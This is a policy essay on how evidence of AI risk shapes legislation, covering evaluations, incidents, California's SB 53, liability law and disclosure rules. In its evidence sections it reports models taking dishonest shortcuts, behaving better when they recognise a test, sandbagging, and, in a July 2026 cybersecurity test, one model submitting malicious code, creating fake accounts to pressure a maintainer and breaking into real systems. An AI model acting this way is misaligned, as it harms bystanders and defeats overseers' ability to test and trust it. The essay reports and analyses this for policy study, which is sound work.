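# How Evidence of AI Risk Shapes Legislation, and What Laws Written Ahead of Advanced AI Would Require

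## Kinds of evidence, and how a law on AI comes about

Since about 2023, legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have debated what legal duties to place on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of the debate concerns the severe harm a model could cause if it helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into critical computer systems, or escapes the control of the people running it. Such harm has not yet happened on the scale that people fear, so legislators have to work from indirect evidence, and the systems they most want to govern may not exist until after they vote. How much evidence they should want before passing a law, and what a law passed before that evidence exists can usefully require, depend on what kinds of evidence are available and how quickly a legislature can act on them.

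### Frontier models and their developers

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models of their time, and *frontier developers* are the companies that train them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models: highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. (A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, learns from a broad mass of data and can then be adapted to many tasks.) Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" over "do" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They thought that no model then in use had such capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

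A statute needs a test that an official can apply, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too loose for that. They suggested the computing power used in training as a starting point. California took this route in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Few companies can afford to work at the frontier. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

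Several US laws and bills address "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits the term to a "foreseeable and material" risk, a description that can be applied only if somebody has evidence of the risk.

### Five kinds of evidence

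*Capability evaluations* measure what a model can do. An evaluator sets a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the result, often against human experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by a range of methods when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Completing a realistic task is good evidence that a model has the capability being tested. Multiple-choice tests provide weaker evidence, because a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with better prompting or tools. Bengio and colleagues also cite experiments in which models scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability scores also don't measure how many people will try to misuse a model or how far they will get.

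In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new AI models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing bioweapons. The tests did not establish that a novice would succeed. A legislator who wants proof of danger before acting will find this evidence too weak, while one who wants proof of safety will find more than enough reason to act. Much of the disagreement over AI law is about which standard of proof is right.

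*Behavioural tests* measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Typically the evaluator gives the model a job, leaves a dishonest shortcut open, and counts how often the model takes it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports such a test on two models from the developer Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. The work rests on one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. A capability score would not show this difference in behaviour, because both models were able to cheat.

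Such results are hard to generalize to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

*Incidents* are events outside the simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against people who had no part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst of these, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer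 into accepting it. No real-world harm followed.

An incident like this shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how common it is. Unlike in most incidents, the total number of runs is known (43), but the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Incidents also provide evidence only after the behaviour has occurred. That is tolerable when the early incidents are small, but much less so if the first clear case could be a catastrophe.

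*Expert judgement* can address questions that tests do not cover. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his organisation needed to think about future AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 cites this warning and notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. It is hard for legislators to decide how to weigh these views, because people normally trust experts on their record, and nobody has a record of predicting a kind of event that has never occurred. Still, the disagreement suggests that the existing tests and incidents do not settle the matter.

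A *forecast* is a claim about the future that people can check later, at least if it is specific. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A law that suited one of these futures could be useless or harmful in another, so this forecast does little to help legislators choose between laws. Bengio and colleagues are more definite about cost. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The trend may not continue, but legislators can use it to estimate roughly how few companies a law would have to cover.

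Of these kinds of evidence, only expert judgement and forecasts directly concern models that nobody has built yet. Evaluations, behavioural tests and incidents concern existing models, so a legislator who relies on them to write a law about future models has to extrapolate.

### When a model suspects a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common since January 2025 for models to tell a test from real deployment. One remedy is to monitor models in use as well, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

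A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic has tried to measure when it does, using tools that read the model's internal states and a judge to score whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

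When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Critics of behavioural testing fear this pattern, where a newer model looks far more honest when it knows it is being watched.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Less expectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. This may be consistent with peralice's finding, since the line peralice added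 also named what the benchmark measured. But if this is right, marking every result down a little can't correct for evaluation awareness, because the error can go either way depending on what the model takes the test to be about.

Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good results are less reliable, which matters for any law that would let a developer release a model on the strength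 of one.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about risk is slow to appear and hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They make no policy recommendations in their report and do not say which mistake is worse.

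Better science would supply only part of the missing evidence, because some of it already exists in company files. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way, and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good commercial or security reasons, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce the work because frontier models are so expensive to develop. Waiting may produce evidence that does not exist yet, but it will not by itself get companies to release what they have.

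David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while it is young, but people then know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the later difficulty to groups that grow up around a technology, come to depend on it, and obstruct control.

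Bengio and colleagues share Collingridge's worry about entrenched technologies, but they also worry about entrenched laws. If both concerns are valid, neither legislating quickly nor waiting is the cautious option. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. Whether a legislature can follow that advice depends on how laws are made and repealed.

### How a bill becomes law

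In the US Congress and nearly every state, a member introduces a bill, committees examine and amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text. In the US Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president, or in a state the governor, can then sign or veto the bill. For example, sponsors introduced California's SB 53 on January 7, 2025, the state Senate passed it on May 28, the Assembly passed it on September 12, and it became law on September 29, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

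In both Congress and California, a veto stops a bill unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. Overrides are rare, so legislators tend to write bills the executive will sign. SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was written to put its recommendations into law. The analysis calls the new bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". The bill relies mainly on disclosure. According to the official digest, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a framework for its frontier models.

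Statutes rarely contain all the detail. A legislature can set a duty, such as requiring developers to test for severe risks, and authorise an agency to decide which tests count. A US federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons. The final rule binds companies much as the statute does, but courts can strike it down if it goes further than the statute allows. The advantage for AI is that legislators can settle the aim now and leave the technical measures to people who will see later evidence, without needing a new majority for each revision. The drawback is that unelected officials make some important choices.

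The European Union and the United Kingdom have no equivalent of the presidential veto in practice. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both adopt it. Much of the working detail can be set out separately from the law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a voluntary code of practice followed in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply. In the UK, a bill passes the Commons and the Lords and then receives royal assent, which is a formality. A government with a Commons majority can usually pass the bills it introduces. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the House of Lords Library found no such bill in January 2026.

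Legislators and their advisers favor four main approaches. Some would rely on existing law until someone shows a harm it cannot handle, because rules based on guesses are likely to miss their target and be hard to repeal. Others would start by requiring developers to produce and disclose evidence, because the companies hold much of the information a legislature would need before passing stronger laws. A third group would pass substantive rules now but have them take effect only when stated conditions are met, so that the political argument is settled before the danger arrives. A fourth would forbid the most advanced systems until their developers show that they are safe, because they think a society may get no chance to correct the mistake of allowing an unsafe one.

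## The case for relying on existing law until harm is shown

If legislators wait, AI companies are still subject to the law of negligence, defective products, contract and fraud, which courts can apply to a new product without a new statute. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that existing law is usually enough. He would let innovation go ahead "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm", and then hold the innovator responsible in court. He accepts that some technologies need new law, but thinks such changes should be rare, modest and general.

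Under this view, anyone who wants a restriction must first show that harm has occurred, so a worrying capability evaluation or an expert's forecast would rarely justify one.

### Old fears

Dickinson begins with the history of the printing press, which the Catholic Church at first welcomed as a "divine art". After Martin Luther's supporters used it to spread his criticisms, the Church began to insist on approving books before publication and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read books before release. Both claimed to be protecting the public, but Dickinson thinks they were largely protecting their own power.

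His other main example is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York by standing on a platform high above a crowd and having the rope cut. The brake caught the platform within inches. Even so, a New York department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 had to remove it because customers refused to ride. Courts dealt with early accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would for any other hazard. Legislatures went further, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles an hour. New York barred women from operating one before 7 a.m., and some women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

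These stories show that legislators can fear the wrong thing and that safety can be a pretext, but Dickinson chose cases that fit his argument, so we can't infer from them how often early laws are mistaken. Elevators were also dangerous, as he acknowledges, and some early statutes required sensible things like safety clutches and automatic doors. General law also had gaps. In an 1895 case he cites, a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. Courts eventually made it much easier to sue manufacturers, but strict liability for defective products arrived only in the mid-twentieth century.

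The printing example also gives the other side an argument. The Crown turned to licensing because, by the time officials found a seditious pamphlet, copies had already spread widely. The purpose of licensing was repressive, but people who want checks before a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) reason in much the same way, because anyone can copy published weights and nobody can recall the copies.

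### Why new rules go wrong

Dickinson argues that even well-meaning legislators lack the information they need to write good rules. He takes this *knowledge problem* from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To regulate self-driving cars well, a legislature would have to know what the sensors and software can do, how much risk people in different places will accept for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars. Experts could supply some of the technical facts, but the rest is scattered among millions of people, many of whom don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. After a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health, and Dickinson doubts that anyone can do better with generative AI.

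This is a good argument against detailed rules for everyday products, where the right trade-off depends heavily on taste. It is weaker against a law meant to prevent an engineered pandemic, because legislators don't need to survey local preferences to know they should prevent one. They would still need to know which models add to the danger and which precautions work, and the evidence on both is poor.

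*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to dominate the officials or legislators who are supposed to control it. Each company has far more at stake in a rule than any one voter, and companies have expertise that officials lack. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative, relying in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The law expanded users' rights, but it contained vague definitions and exceptions that favored the industry, and small firms faced proportionately higher compliance costs.

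Legislators are likely to depend even more on companies when they write laws for frontier AI, because so few firms train these models. The burden on small rivals is less of a concern if a law covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, as California's SB 53 does. Capture can also prevent legislation. If companies with a lot at stake tend to get their way, they will sometimes block a rule that the public needs.

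Once a rule exists, it can be hard to change, a problem legal scholars call *ossification*. A US agency has to support a new rule with layers of analysis and prepare to defend it in court, so it may put off updating an old one. Agency staff also have lopsided incentives. Dickinson's example is the Food and Drug Administration, where officials take the blame if they approve a harmful drug but seldom if they delay a good one. He prefers broad standards, such as a duty of reasonable care, to precise rules, because a judge can apply a standard to whatever technology exists at the time. Companies can more easily see what precise rules require of them, but he thinks such rules become outdated.

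His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. The act punished people who got into certain computers without authorization or "exceeded" the authorization they had. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which came to mean almost anything connected to the internet. An employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, could now arguably be violating the act. Employers used it in ordinary workplace disputes, and prosecutors gained wide discretion over whom to charge.

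The Supreme Court narrowed the act only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a license-plate database for personal reasons, against his department's rules. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorization, because he was entitled to see the information. Lower courts had disagreed on the question for years.

The case supports Dickinson's claim that a law about a technology can grow far beyond its purpose as the technology spreads. It gives less support to his preferred remedy, because much of the trouble came from a vague phrase that Congress left to the courts, which took decades to settle its meaning. A tighter definition might have avoided the problem.

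### What general law can already do

ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that defamation law can handle such cases because it has never required a human author. A company can be liable if it designed the system badly, or if it learns of the false statement and keeps publishing it.

Physical accidents are harder when nobody can say why an AI system failed. A victim who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, and the inner workings of a neural network may not reveal any particular mistake. Dickinson lists several ways around this:

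- Under *strict liability*, the company pays for the injury whether or not it was careless.
- Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court presumes carelessness if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. The defendant then has to show that it took adequate care.
- Under a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task.

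Courts have already extended the law in this direction. In 2013, a federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go forward even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug. Dickinson's position is persuasive for harms on this scale, because the company can usually pay and courts can apply what they learn from each case to the next. But most of this is state law, so a federal statute that overrode it could remove some of these remedies.

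### The learning period for human spaceflight

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that the best policy comes from experience and that early regulation cuts the "learning period" short. Congress has written a learning period into the law on commercial human spaceflight, barring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2004 from making most rules to protect the people on board.

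The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* section lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft only after it has caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or contributed to an unplanned event that posed a high risk of one. The agency must describe the incident when it issues the rule. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

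The restriction was supposed to last eight years, until December 2012. Congress has since changed the end date eight times: once in 2012, twice in 2015, twice in 2023 and three times in 2024. One extension lasted only from March to May 2024. The most recent moved the date from January 1, 2025 to January 1, 2028, which is still the date on the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page. If Congress doesn't change the date again, the learning period will have lasted 23 years.

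The exception for actual harm has not yet led to a regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) identifies one event that met the condition, the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA was allowed but not required to respond with a rule, and it did not. That may have been reasonable, since the accident investigators did not recommend new regulations.

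Congress also tried to find out when the spaceflight industry would be ready for regulation. In 2015 it told the FAA to propose ways of measuring readiness, and the agency did so in 2017. In a 2023 review required by Congress, RAND found that the measures were too vague for a scientifically valid assessment and had no targets. The FAA said that year that the industry was ready. An advisory committee that included the spaceflight companies disagreed, saying the industry would be ready only when flights were routine, "which could take decades".

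The policy's defenders can point to a decent record. By May 2025 there had been 51 licensed or permitted commercial human spaceflights, and no paying passenger or member of the public had died. But so few flights can't show that the vehicles are very safe. It is also unclear how much anyone learned because of the ban. RAND did not find that it had helped the industry develop voluntary standards, and the FAA suggested that the lack of regulation might have held back those standards.

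Congress wrote a fairly clear requirement for evidence, which even near misses could satisfy. But if engineers found a dangerous flaw before it caused problems in flight, the FAA could not make an occupant-safety rule against it. A similar law for AI would let a regulator act on an incident but not on laboratory test results. Congress set an end date to keep the ban from lasting indefinitely, but has repeatedly postponed it. Even if the ban ends in 2028, rules would not follow immediately, because the FAA has estimated that it needs about five years to get from its first consultations to a final rule.

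The biggest difference from frontier AI is who bears the risk. The learning period applies to people who have chosen to board a rocket after reading a warning. To protect everyone else, the U.S. Code requires a license before launch and lets the government impose any other conditions public safety requires, without waiting for an accident. Congress never suspended these public safety rules, and they are the better comparison for AI because the people most at risk from a catastrophic misuse would mostly be bystanders.

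### Harm too large for a lawsuit

Dickinson's modern examples are mostly accidents, false statements and consumer deception. He does not discuss a disaster that costs more than the responsible company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. The largest developers could pay for a disaster that did a few billion dollars of damage, so this problem mainly concerns smaller developers and the worst outcomes.

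Another difficulty is that negligence law generally covers only harms that a reasonable person would have foreseen. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen that killed people, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the attack, or that the terrorist's crime, rather than the model, was the legal cause of the deaths. The first argument gets weaker as developers publish their own warnings about bioweapons. The second might still succeed, and a court would decide the case only after the deaths had occurred.

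Strict liability would spare the victims from proving carelessness, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to the attack, and a court could still treat the crime as the real cause. Res ipsa loquitur depends on knowing how a kind of accident ordinarily happens, and nobody knows that when the first one occurs. Diamantis's test has the same problem, because there would be no average to compare with. Changing the liability rules also would not increase the amount a bankrupt company could pay the victims.

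Dickinson recommends private insurance for losses that are nobody's fault, like the policies people hold for car accidents and medical bills. Such policies help victims but do little to make a developer careful. Compulsory liability insurance would do more, because insurers could charge reckless developers more or refuse to cover them. Space launch companies already face a similar requirement. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, they must insure against the "maximum probable loss" to third parties or show that they can pay it. The Code also provides for the federal government to pay claims above that amount, up to a further $1.5 billion plus inflation since 1989.

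To copy this for AI, somebody would have to estimate the maximum probable loss from a frontier model. Insurers usually work from records of past losses, and none exist for an AI-assisted pandemic. If the estimate were too low, the original problem would return for losses above the limit. Requiring the insurance would also mean legislating before harm occurs, which Dickinson advises against, although he might accept a general requirement for all very dangerous activities.

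Some victims cannot be compensated. Relatives can sue over a death, but if AI systems permanently escaped human control, there might be no working court to hear a claim, and a developer who expected that outcome would have no lawsuit to fear. Changing liability or insurance rules would not solve this. Defenders of relying on existing law can reply that such scenarios are speculative and that people have predicted ruin from new technologies before. But people could survive and learn from the early failures of the technologies in Dickinson's history, so that history is weak evidence about a failure from which they could not recover.

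The weight these scenarios deserve depends partly on what developers know about their own models, and general law is slow to make them disclose it. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only after somebody has sued. An insurer could ask for a developer's test results before pricing a policy, but general tort law doesn't require the developer to buy one.

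## The case for laws that first make developers produce evidence

Supporters of disclosure laws want to close this gap by requiring developers to test their models, record the results and show them to outsiders before anyone gets hurt. They agree with Dickinson that legislators know too little to write detailed safety rules for AI. But they think a legislature should respond by passing laws that help it learn, whereas he concludes that it should usually hold back.

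### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is procedural. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, because a mistaken ban may do a lot of damage. But Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these rules will produce evidence and a mistaken one does little harm beyond extra paperwork.

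Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023, is one example. The chatbot was usually helpful but sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could learn little from the incident.

Casper and colleagues list 15 things a government could do to get more evidence. They checked seven governments (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) against the list in February 2025. The table groups the 15 by type and shows how many governments had fully adopted each.

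| Type | Objective, with the number of governments out of seven |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks (5) |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier models (3); basic facts about the model and its intended uses (1); internal risk assessments (3); independent risk assessments (0); plans to reduce risks (1); monitoring reports after release (1); security measures (1); computing power used (0); shutdown procedures (1) |
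| Accountability | Access to these documents for officials and, with redactions, the public (0); power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers (0); whistleblower protections (2); incident reporting (2) |
| Labelling | Marks on AI-generated content (1) |

The EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. Brazil, China and South Korea had three each, while Canada, the UK and the US had only the institute. Casper and colleagues treated a Brazilian bill as enacted when only the Senate had passed it, so even this count is slightly generous. No government fully required an independent risk assessment, which would be the main way to check a developer's own account.

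Much of the list consists of documents that companies otherwise have a legal reason not to write. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, in which the company's internal communications counted against it. If a statute requires the record, a company can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down, and it has a strong reason to fix any danger it has recorded.

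A documentation law works less well when developers can choose which risks to assess. A developer that never tests whether its model helps with bioweapons will have no bad result to record. So the law probably has to name the risks that developers must assess, and legislators need some idea of those risks before they can write even a law that only requires documentation.

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues considered the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to act on. By July 2025, members of Bommasani's group were making more definite recommendations. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, and outside testers to disclose who paid them and whether they were free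 to publish bad results. They also wanted large developers to tell the public, not only officials, about their safety practices.

Two of the group's other proposals concern evidence that developers do not have. One is a system for collecting reports of harm after release, modelled on the one the US government uses for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other is a legal *safe harbor*, which would protect outside researchers who act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, these researchers often have to defeat its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

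Bommasani's group and its critics ended up with fairly similar views on disclosure. Bommasani's group puts more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It is also warier of using computing power or cost alone to decide whom to regulate. Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor measures of risk, but think they are good enough for deciding who has to file paperwork.

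### Asking for evidence as a way to delay

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements next to a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to the "hypothetical risks" behind California's SB 1047. They leave out the words that would identify the industry and invite readers to guess which one each passage is about.

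The quiz is meant as a warning, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by funding doubtful research and then saying the science was unsettled. AI companies pay for much of the research on AI, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose.

Similar wording doesn't show similar motives, however, because someone with honest doubts and someone trying to delay regulation could write the same sentence. Tobacco and oil companies also publicly disputed serious harms that their own research pointed to, whereas nobody has shown that an AI company is hiding proof of a coming catastrophe. Casper and colleagues picked cases in which the alarm turned out to be justified, and Dickinson picked cases in which it turned out to be exaggerated, so neither set of cases shows how often alarms are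 right.

A better test of good faith is whether people who ask for more evidence will support a law that would produce it. Bommasani's group passes this test, and its members raised the history of tobacco and fossil fuels themselves. People who oppose both restrictions and disclosure on the grounds that the evidence is too thin are harder to trust, since companies may never volunteer the evidence that would settle the question.

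There are also honest reasons to oppose disclosure. One is cost, but Casper and colleagues note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what is on the list. Another is the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good reply, but they have less to say about trade secrets, which have since become the hardest practical problem.

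### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to adopt and follow safety commitments without specifying what those commitments should be, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. It also had some substantive rules, including that developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of them. Developers would also have needed an independent audit every year. The state attorney general could have sued, so a court might have had to decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough.

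In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. But he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and said this focus could give the public a false sense of security.

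It is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied him. If the state can't wait for a catastrophe, it needs evidence from another source, and the message did not say how much would be enough.

Newsom then convened an expert working group led by Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who was also one of Bommasani's co-authors. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, the group said that evidence-based policy could draw on simulation, modelling and history as well as on observed harm. It noted that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode. The group took no position on any particular bill.

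State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, after the group reported, he added duties to disclose. Several of the group's main recommendations became law in some form:

- The group wanted developers to tell the public how they manage severe risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model.
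- The group wanted a system for reporting dangerous events. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- The group wanted protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 provides it, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents.

SB 53 left out most of the outside checking the group had recommended. The group had summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and called for independent risk assessments, with a safe harbor for the researchers who carry them out. A July draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The final law, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, and it has no safe harbor. It also omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model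 that posed an unreasonable risk.

### What three states now require

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws apply mainly to the largest developers, and their basic requirements are the same. A developer must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A shorter deadline helps officials respond, but what developers have to report probably matters more. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts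 only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The July 2026 incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, would probably not have to be reported, since nobody was hurt and the model's deception was aimed at outsiders. Legislators would want to know about such incidents because they give some warning before the harm is serious, but a reporting law that mostly covers injuries will miss them.

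Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California and New York have no such requirement. California does more than New York to protect whistleblowers. It bars retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, while New York's RAISE Act leaves employees to rely on the state's general labor law.

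The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Large developers under both laws have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a single first violation would be less than 0.2% of that revenue. A fine that size may be enough to get a developer to file a form on time, but it is unlikely to outweigh a serious commercial reason to keep something quiet. A developer caught lying would also suffer bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits.

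### What outside reviewers found, and what they could not publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks from its own models. METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the models automating research and development, but did not think the report established this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, including its own tests.

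Preparing for an outside review can also turn up new facts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR's review, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without the review, Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident so soon.

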